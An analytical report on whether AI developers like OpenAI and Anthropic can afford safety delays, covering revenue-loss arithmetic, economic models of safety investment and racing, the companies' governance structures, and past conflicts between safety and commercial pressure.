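Suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter and is growing by 50 percent a quarter, which is close to Anthropic's recent results. If it postpones its next model by one quarter and growth stops until the release, revenue stays at $17 billion instead of rising to $25.5 billion, so the developer forgoes $8.5 billion. In the next quarter, it earns $25.5 billion instead of $38.25 billion and forgoes another $12.75 billion.

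The gap keeps widening because the developer stays one quarter behind its original path. If g is the growth rate per quarter, the total after n quarters is:

revenue forgone = $17 billion × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)

The developer needs much less cash than this to get through the delay. It owes $17.7 billion for compute, and staff and other cash costs add $4.6 billion, as they did at Anthropic in the third quarter. With $17 billion coming in, it needs only $5.3 billion from its reserves. It could have used the forgone revenue to expand, but it doesn't need that money to pay its existing bills.

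The next table repeats the calculation with slower growth and constant bills. The last column gives the total the developer must draw from its reserves before sales cover its bills.

| Growth per quarter | Forgone in the delayed quarter ($ billion) | Forgone in the next quarter ($ billion) | Forgone within a year ($ billion) | Reserves needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 | 12.75 | 69.1 | 5.3 |
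| 20% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 18.2 |

The fastest-growing developer gives up the most revenue but needs the smallest reserve, because its sales soon exceed its bills. At 5 percent growth, the developer would have needed $12.9 billion in reserves even without the delay. A fast-growing company is therefore likely to lose a lot of revenue during a delay but be able to afford it, while a slow-growing one may lose little revenue but lack the money to wait.

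A delay can also affect conditional funding. If the first developer had been growing by 50 percent a quarter all year, the delay would reduce its revenue over the twelve months to the end of the delayed quarter from $61.4 billion to $52.9 billion. A funder whose payment depended on a revenue target between those two figures could withhold the money.

For longer delays, rivals matter more. If they also wait, customers have nowhere better to go, and the developer's sales might stay at $17 billion. If they release better models, its sales might halve every quarter, which is roughly how fast a typical frontier model lost its share of revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace. The developer's reserves would then last this long:

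| Reserves at the start | Rivals also wait | Rivals release better models |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6 months | 2 months |
| $50 billion | 2 years and 4 months | 9 months |
| $249 billion | 12 years | 3 years |

With $10 billion, the developer can afford a three-month delay only if its rivals wait too, but with $50 billion it can afford the delay whether or not they wait.

The halving is probably too pessimistic for a whole company, since large businesses switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. Assuming that growth stops may also be too pessimistic, because new customers could keep adopting the current model. But $249 billion is roughly what Anthropic had after its listing, and the table makes Anthropic's position look too comfortable, because its compute payments rise sharply in late 2027. OpenAI would start from a weaker position than this example, since it lost more than $10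 billion in the third quarter without any such delay.

### What customers will pay to make safe

Customers who suffer from a model's mistakes have a reason to pay for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how one AI provider and several competing business customers divide that spending. The customers might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give bad legal advice about canceling a booking.

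The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each customer then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to produce. Tsoy assumes that only the customers bear the cost of accidents. A customer's cost for each unit it produces is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, and k is the amount the customer adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for the customer's particular task. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, b measures how expensive the remaining accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevent them.

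In the solution, each customer tops up the provider's safety work to a target level. If the provider does more, customers do less, but total safety never falls. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but it keeps only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat fee above its computing costs and its customers still do some safety work themselves, it invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would be best for the industry, where φ is its share of the gain from each deal. When φ and ρ are both one half, that fraction is a quarter. The customers would benefit from jointly paying the provider to do more, but each one negotiates alone.

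Competition among the customers has the opposite effect. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so customers generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A legal minimum can raise safety further, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

These results concern ordinary errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the welfare measure in the main analysis doesn't count the harm accidents do to consumers. The model also has only one provider, so it leaves out pressure from competitors. It gives a reason to expect customers to pay for fewer chatbot mistakes, though less than they collectively should, but no reason to expect them to pay for a delay that protects people outside the market.

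### Why well-funded developers might still race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the fear of rivals directly. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of compute for making their models more capable. They start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Each tries to maximize:

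payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total hazard that the three developers create, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. T is the number of months a developer takes to finish, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is the chance of winning it, and B is what the business is worth without the prize. A developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning, but also raises H because it has had less time for safety research.

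Finishing one month sooner raises a developer's payoff by about 2.75 percent, not counting the added danger. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting and the rest from better odds of winning the prize. A developer that speeds up alone adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together. The three therefore keep racing unless one more month of delay by all of them would lower H by at least 0.0825, or three times 0.0275. Under a common rule that set the same pace for everyone, the extra month would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.0025, because the delay would not change any developer's odds of winning.

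For example, suppose waiting another month would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 74 percent. That would lower H by about 0.04, which is enough for developers under a common rule to wait, but not enough for developers who are racing.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
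| One of three almost stops | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The same progress takes 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. If one developer almost stops on its own, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it does under the common rule.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the importance of speed until the racing developers chose to spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for developers to race this hard, not whether they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about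 12 percent, no value for the importance of speed makes the three developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a fast takeoff than in general.

The payoff also leaves out shareholders, loans, compute bills and income from customers during the race. The developers race because they want the prize, and would do so even if a donor covered all their costs. A developer freed from financial pressure could wait, but might still want to race.

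### The case that commercial success serves safety

Supporters of commercial AI development can accept much of this and still argue that a developer should make as much money as it can, because if powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, it matters which company builds it. Dario Amodei said on the day Anthropic went public that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" was in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

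Revenue pays for safety researchers and the compute they use. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and people who work at a frontier developer can study those dangers before the models are released. If a safety method works and doesn't drive customers away, rivals can copy it. Governments also consult the companies that build the strongest systems, so a leading developer can argue for rules that its competitors would have to follow.

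A developer also has commercial reasons to be careful, because customers may leave after an accident that costs them money. Investors might pay more for a developer they trust to avoid such accidents. SAN suggested in June that Anthropic's listing would test this, while Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Anthropic then sold its shares above the expected price range, but its sales were growing so fast that the price is weak evidence of how investors value safety.

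On this view, a developer without money has no influence. Its staff leave, its customers move to companies that may be less careful, and the race continues. Gan's result for a developer that almost stops on its own supports part of this argument, because the other two developers still leave the chance of catastrophe at 57 percent. Anthropic seems to reason similarly. Mowshowitz reports that it is willing to host outside evaluators but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. The delay example also supports the argument, since only a developer with large reserves could wait long while its rivals kept releasing models.

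### What would make each side right

The commercial argument depends on how developers spend the extra money. If Gan's three developers each devoted 25 percent of their compute to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though they would also race faster. More money for safety could therefore help a great deal. But a developer whose revenue doubles could spend nearly all of the increase on capability research and computing contracts.

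A careful developer's effect on safety also depends on whether it replaces a reckless one or joins the race alongside it. In Gan's model, adding a third racing developer to the first two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, while a common rule for all three would lower it to 6 percent. If the newcomer joins in the hope of winning such a rule, and the rule would not happen without it, it would need about a one in three chance of success just to offset the danger it adds. But the model treats all developers as identical. A newcomer that took most of a reckless rival's customers, or discovered a safety method that everyone adopted, could justify joining with a much lower chance of winning the rule.

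Critics would be right if the dangers that matter most fall on people who aren't customers, because developers would then lose business mainly over less important accidents. They would also be right if influence didn't require a frontier developer's budget. Government institutes already test frontier models for a tiny fraction of the cost of training them, although they depend on developers to act on the results.

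The hardest condition for the commercial side is that the developer must give up sales when its tests find a serious danger. Large reserves make that possible, but success also brings larger commitments. From October 2027, a delay would drain Anthropic's reserves about three times as fast as an earlier delay would, unless its sales had grown by then.

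## Do special legal structures keep safety decisions out of funders' hands?

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can't simply replace the board after a costly safety decision. A nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of Anthropic's seven. Both companies also have a legal form that lets directors give up profit for the public's benefit. But these arrangements don't provide the money to cover a delay, and a company that needs money badly enough may try to change its structure.

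### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

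Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors have no guidance from the statute or the courts on how to strike this balance when the interests conflict. The statute protects a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and chose something a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

Suppose Millbrook is a public benefit corporation, and its testers find that its new model could help a novice attack a hospital. Its directors can approve a four-month delay that costs $60 million, because the hospital's interests count in their decision. But they could probably also defend releasing the model with some extra monitoring, if they had studied the risk and had nothing personal to gain.

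Directors of an ordinary company can also sacrifice some profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. According to Fried and Reiter, the public benefit form allows sacrifices that are large, obvious and continuing. This form therefore matters more for a decision to abandon a line of models than for a two-week delay.

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. The hospital could not bring this kind of suit, although it might sue Millbrook under other laws after an attack. Most shareholders have more reason to complain about a delay than about a hasty release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the trust partly because the legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

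### OpenAI's capped-profit company

In 2019, OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company that its nonprofit's board controlled. Investors bought a claim on profits but could not elect directors, and only a minority of the directors could have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually owned 49 percent of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it could not choose any directors.

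OpenAI also capped what each investor could receive. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, so an investor who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

A cap can make investors more patient, but only when very large profits are possible. The table shows this investor's expected return from releasing a risky model now or delaying it.

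| Choice | Average return without a cap | Average return with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with an even chance of $3 billion or nothing | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| Delay, and receive $1 billion for certain | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Release now, with an even chance of $300 million or nothing | $150 million | $150 million |
| Delay, and receive $100 million for certain | $100 million | $100 million |

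When billions are at stake, the cap makes the investor prefer the delay to the gamble. When the sums are a tenth as large, the investor prefers the gamble with or without a cap, because no outcome reaches $1 billion. OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the cap, so the nonprofit never received any surplus from the cap.

The board's control had more immediate effects. The directors had no duty to protect investors' returns, and in November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, but within days they agreed to reinstate him.

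### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would have been a large shareholder but lost control of the company. Fried and Reiter attribute the proposal partly to SoftBank, which had made some of its funding conditional on a restructuring that removed the cap.

OpenAI needed approval to restructure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it mostly operates. After talks with them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The investors got rid of the cap on their returns, but the nonprofit kept its power over the board because public officials insisted on it.

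The final version took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and a right to more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47 percent. Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent in November 2026, though OpenAI's share sales may have diluted it. Dilution wouldn't affect control, because the Foundation elects directors through a special class of stock and needs only one share of it.

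The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. The attorneys general expect it to use these powers to further OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
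- On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

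The third condition goes further than Delaware's public benefit law, which lets Millbrook's directors weigh the $60 million cost of a delay against the danger to the hospital. The condition forbids OpenAI's directors to make that kind of trade-off. They still have to decide whether a delay serves the mission, and they might decide it doesn't if they think a less careful rival would take the lead.

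The other shareholders' only power over the board is to remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, by a two-thirds vote. But the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with its own choices. And on the October 2025 figures, Microsoft held 27 of the other shareholders' 74 percent, enough to block such a vote by itself.

#### Who can stop an OpenAI model

An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. As chief executive, Altman then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, or designates someone else to decide. The Foundation's committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns of the danger in time and is willing to act.

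Its willingness may depend on how independent the Foundation is. At first, all of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She considers the restructuring stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, but notes that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how the new structure works in practice.

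The Foundation also has a large financial interest of its own. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake of about a quarter is worth roughly $300 billion. A decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $30 billion it could have spent on charity.

Two of its directors are somewhat removed from these pressures. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

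### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed with five classes of common stock, each with different rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of them, and the prospectus covers the rest.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
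| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of general votes | Yes |

#### Class T: the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it exerts influence by choosing directors and giving advice. The trust's own share has no expiry date.

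The other directors are elected in a general vote, in which the trust's share doesn't count. The trust could therefore choose a board majority that supported a delay, but it couldn't remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board.

#### Class F: the founders

The founders' majority also applies to electing the three directors the trust doesn't choose, and issuing more shares to the public can't dilute that majority. The seven founders who control the single Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no say in how the share votes, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

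If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the Class A votes. Public shareholders could therefore decide an issue if, for example, three founders supported it, three opposed it and one abstained. The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders can name ranked successors in confidence, so outsiders may not know who is next.

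After the Class F share expires, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Shareholders would then have more votes, but changing the board would take them time because only some of the seats would come up for election each year. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors.

#### Classes E, N and A

Employees' Class E shares let them vote on changes to specified protections in Anthropic's governance. Employees also have informal power because they can threaten to leave.

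Besides the Class N shares for suppliers, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for charitable giving. This fund is separate from the trust and gives it no money or votes.

The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic's prospectus warns that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

### If the trust wants to replace a director

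The trust's power over Anthropic's board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The committee might object if the trustees decided to replace one of their four directors for being too willing to release dangerous models.

If votes alone decided this dispute, the trust would win, because only the Class T share carries a vote on that seat and neither the founders nor the public can outvote the trustees. But the prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has this power, and it is less clear how much a committee's objection would matter. If both sides claimed their candidate held the seat, Delaware's Court of Chancery could decide which one did.

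A private agreement might also limit the trust's appointments. LessWrong user loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter referred to a voting agreement that apparently included the trust. Anthropic had not published this agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders couldn't check it for such limits.

Replacing the director would still not, by itself, delay a model's release. The new director would have to persuade at least three others to overrule management, or to replace the chief executive if he refused to comply. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to refer such a release decision to the board. The trustees would therefore need to hear about the danger early. Before the listing, the charter entitled them to advance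 notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust has also been slow to use its powers. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own, even though the trust had the legal right to a majority.

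### How the trust itself can change

The lawyers who described the trust in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gave three ways to amend its terms:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, which was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders votes for the change, without the trustees' consent.

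The lawyers called the third route a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. They also said the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

The exact threshold matters but has been hard to establish. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that one way to change the trust's shares required 85 percent of the general voting power. By October 2026, the charter no longer let shareholders override the trust, so loops concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement, which was private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, also found shortly before the listing that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

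The founders' voting share changes who can use a failsafe of this kind. If the old 85 percent threshold still applied and the Class F share counted toward it, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. All the other shareholders together would have at most 49.9 percent, so they could not reach any supermajority without the founders.

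The current rule is evidently different, because Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Under either rule, outside investors can't overrule the trust by themselves. A mechanism meant to protect investors from the trustees now mainly gives power to the founders.

The founders also have a financial stake in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but each would still keep about $4 billion worth. If they agreed with investors that a delay was too expensive, the trust might have to resist the company's founders and staff.

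### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can also outvote their other shareholders. Zuckerberg's power comes from shares with ten votes each. If everyone else has one vote per share, a founder with ten-vote shares needs to own just over 9 percent of the company to hold most of the votes. A founder who sold or gave away enough shares to fall below that level would lose control.

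Anthropic's founders could each give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the Class F share. This makes it easier for them to reduce their financial interest without handing control to investors. But they could also keep control of the company after they had little money left in it, so a bad decision would cost them less.

The larger difference is that Meta and SpaceX have no separate trust or foundation that can choose most of the directors. Zuckerberg can replace directors who object to releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's four trust-appointed directors can outvote the other three to block a release the founders want. Founder control protects a careful founder from impatient investors, but it also protects a reckless one, and outsiders can't tell in advance which kind of decision it will protect.

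Investors have often been willing to buy shares with little voting power. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, show that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies' shares have beaten comparable ones by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Their performance doesn't prove that founder control makes companies more valuable, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms. But it does suggest that a developer in high demand can raise money without giving investors control.

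### The dispute over Anthropic's trust

Defenders of the trust can point out that the trustees have no shares whose value a delay could reduce, that they choose a majority of the board, and that no outside investor can vote them out. Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen, but he also calls the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the company's mission or could make the trustees less independent.

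Critics doubt that the trust has real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The listing weakened the first objection as it applies to outside investors. The second still stands because there is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management or investors on a major safety decision.

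#### Who the trustees are

Another criticism is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October 2026:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health |
| Richard Fontaine | National security |
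| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics |

None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, yet they would have to judge technical claims from the managers they oversee. Anthropic (2026) says it values a wide range of expertise. Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs advises the US government on defense and technology. A trustee can ask specialists for help, and doesn't need to have trained models to recognize that managers are hiding bad news.

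The trust once had such a specialist in Christiano, one of its original trustees, who joined the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Another former trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led California's working group on frontier models, according to Anthropic. He left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer, and his seat was still vacant in October. Trustees who might want to work for Anthropic later have a reason to stay on good terms with its management, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

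#### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter have nearly the opposite worry, that people who answer to nobody might do too much and harm both investors and their own mission. They found only one company before OpenAI, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that had both profit-seeking investors and independent directors who could override them for the sake of a conflicting mission.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes privately. In 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights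 to sell the ice cream.

Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, and former directors have challenged the changes in court. If the changes survive, they will show that an owner can remove mission directors by changing the rules about who may serve.

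Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. They conclude that giving investors a way to remove such directors can reduce the risk, but acknowledge that it also makes the directors less able to protect the public. Two failures are not much evidence of how often these structures fail. Ben & Jerry's structure worked for 20 years, and OpenAI's directors may have had reasons other than safety for dismissing Altman. But the cases suggest that the legal power to make a decision is of limited use if owners or staff can undo the decision's effects.

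### Which pressures each structure blocks

Each arrangement blocks some of the ways in which a need for money can affect a safety decision.

| Structure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The argument that directors must put shareholders' profits first | Shareholders' power to elect different directors |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Investors' interest in profits above the cap | Their interest in everything below it |
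| OpenAI Foundation | Investors' control of the board, and financial arguments about safety | The Foundation's own wealth, and the need for new investment |
| Anthropic's trust (Class T) | Shareholders' control of most board seats | Pressure from founders and employees, who can overrule the trust |
| Anthropic's founder share (Class F) | Public shareholders' control of the other seats | The founders' own financial interests and judgment |
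| Non-voting shares (Class N) | Suppliers' votes | Conditions in suppliers' contracts |
| Founder control at Meta and SpaceX | Other shareholders' votes | The founder's own wish to release a model |

The table omits employees' Class E shares because staff could either help the founders weaken the trust or refuse to.

None of these structures reduces a compute bill, relaxes a supplier's revenue target or stops customers from leaving for a newer model. Fried and Reiter add that safeguards at one or two companies may achieve little if rivals without them rush to take the business those companies give up.

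A developer that needs money may also have to renegotiate its legal structure, as OpenAI did when it removed its profit cap. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, and unlike OpenAI's directors, they wouldn't have to replace any funding lost as a result.

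Anthropic was never a charity, so it didn't need the same approval to set up its trust. If investors demanded a weaker trust in return for new money, the founders and employees could apparently agree to it. Anthropic's reserves give it little reason to accept such a demand soon, but that could change if its sales stalled for several years.

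## What has happened when safety and money conflicted?

Only a few conflicts between safety and money have become public. At OpenAI, financial pressure probably helped reverse a board decision in 2023 and deprive a safety team of compute soon afterward. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. The same month, it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, which put a $200 million contract and other business at risk.

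### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft and the other investors also stood to lose much of their investment if the company collapsed.

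None of them could vote the directors out, but Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. If they had left, the company would have had almost no staff. The directors agreed to take Altman back, and Stokel-Walker notes that most of those who had removed him left the board. The share sale went ahead over the following months.

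The evidence suggests that the directors did not dismiss Altman over a dangerous model. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, also said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. But OpenAI never published the full report, and it had already reinstated Altman when the new board hired the lawyers.

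Candor and safety are also hard to separate completely, because directors can't judge whether a model is safe to release if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Money therefore explains the reinstatement much better than the dismissal. The people who forced the board to back down had large sums at stake and could act within days. Employees had other motives too, including loyalty to Altman and anger at directors who would not explain themselves. Nobody can tell how many would have signed the letter without a pending share sale.

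### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years.

That wording made the promise smaller than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI spread the compute evenly over the four years, and the first year's portion was 20 percent of its total use that year. If total use then tripled each year, as OpenAI's compute spending roughly has, the team's share would fall to about 7 percent in the second year, 2 percent in the third and less than 1 percent in the fourth.

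A fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would have been about $1 billion. OpenAI never published the amount it promised, but the promise was probably worth less than that, since it covered only compute the company had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

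There is good evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, because Leike was in a position to know and the team was disbanded with more than three years left. The evidence that money was the reason is weaker. Chips were scarce, and the company also needed them for its products and next models, so every chip given to the team had a commercial cost. But OpenAI's managers may also have thought other groups would use the compute better. Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman probably also hurt the team's standing.

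### What the safety policies allow if rivals go ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe the tests and safeguards each company requires before it develops or releases more dangerous models. Both have rewritten their policies several times and given themselves more freedom to respond to a careless rival.

| Date | Policy | If a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards |
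|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless development |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No exception |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic would pause only if it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was material |

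In 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer already posed a serious danger, because a similar model from Anthropic would add little to that danger. The company promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI also set conditions for adjusting its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

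Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went further, dropping the company's promise to pause whenever a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the promise with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and committed to regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

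Both earlier versions of the promise had an exception for reckless rivals, so *The pause Anthropic deleted* goes too far in describing it as unconditional. The new condition is still much weaker. The newsletter Memorandum reports that independent evaluators considered it substantially harder to trigger. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the company is ahead and whether the danger is material. Two developers could each believe the other was ahead, and then neither would pause. In September 2026, when OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic could plausibly have said it was not in the lead.

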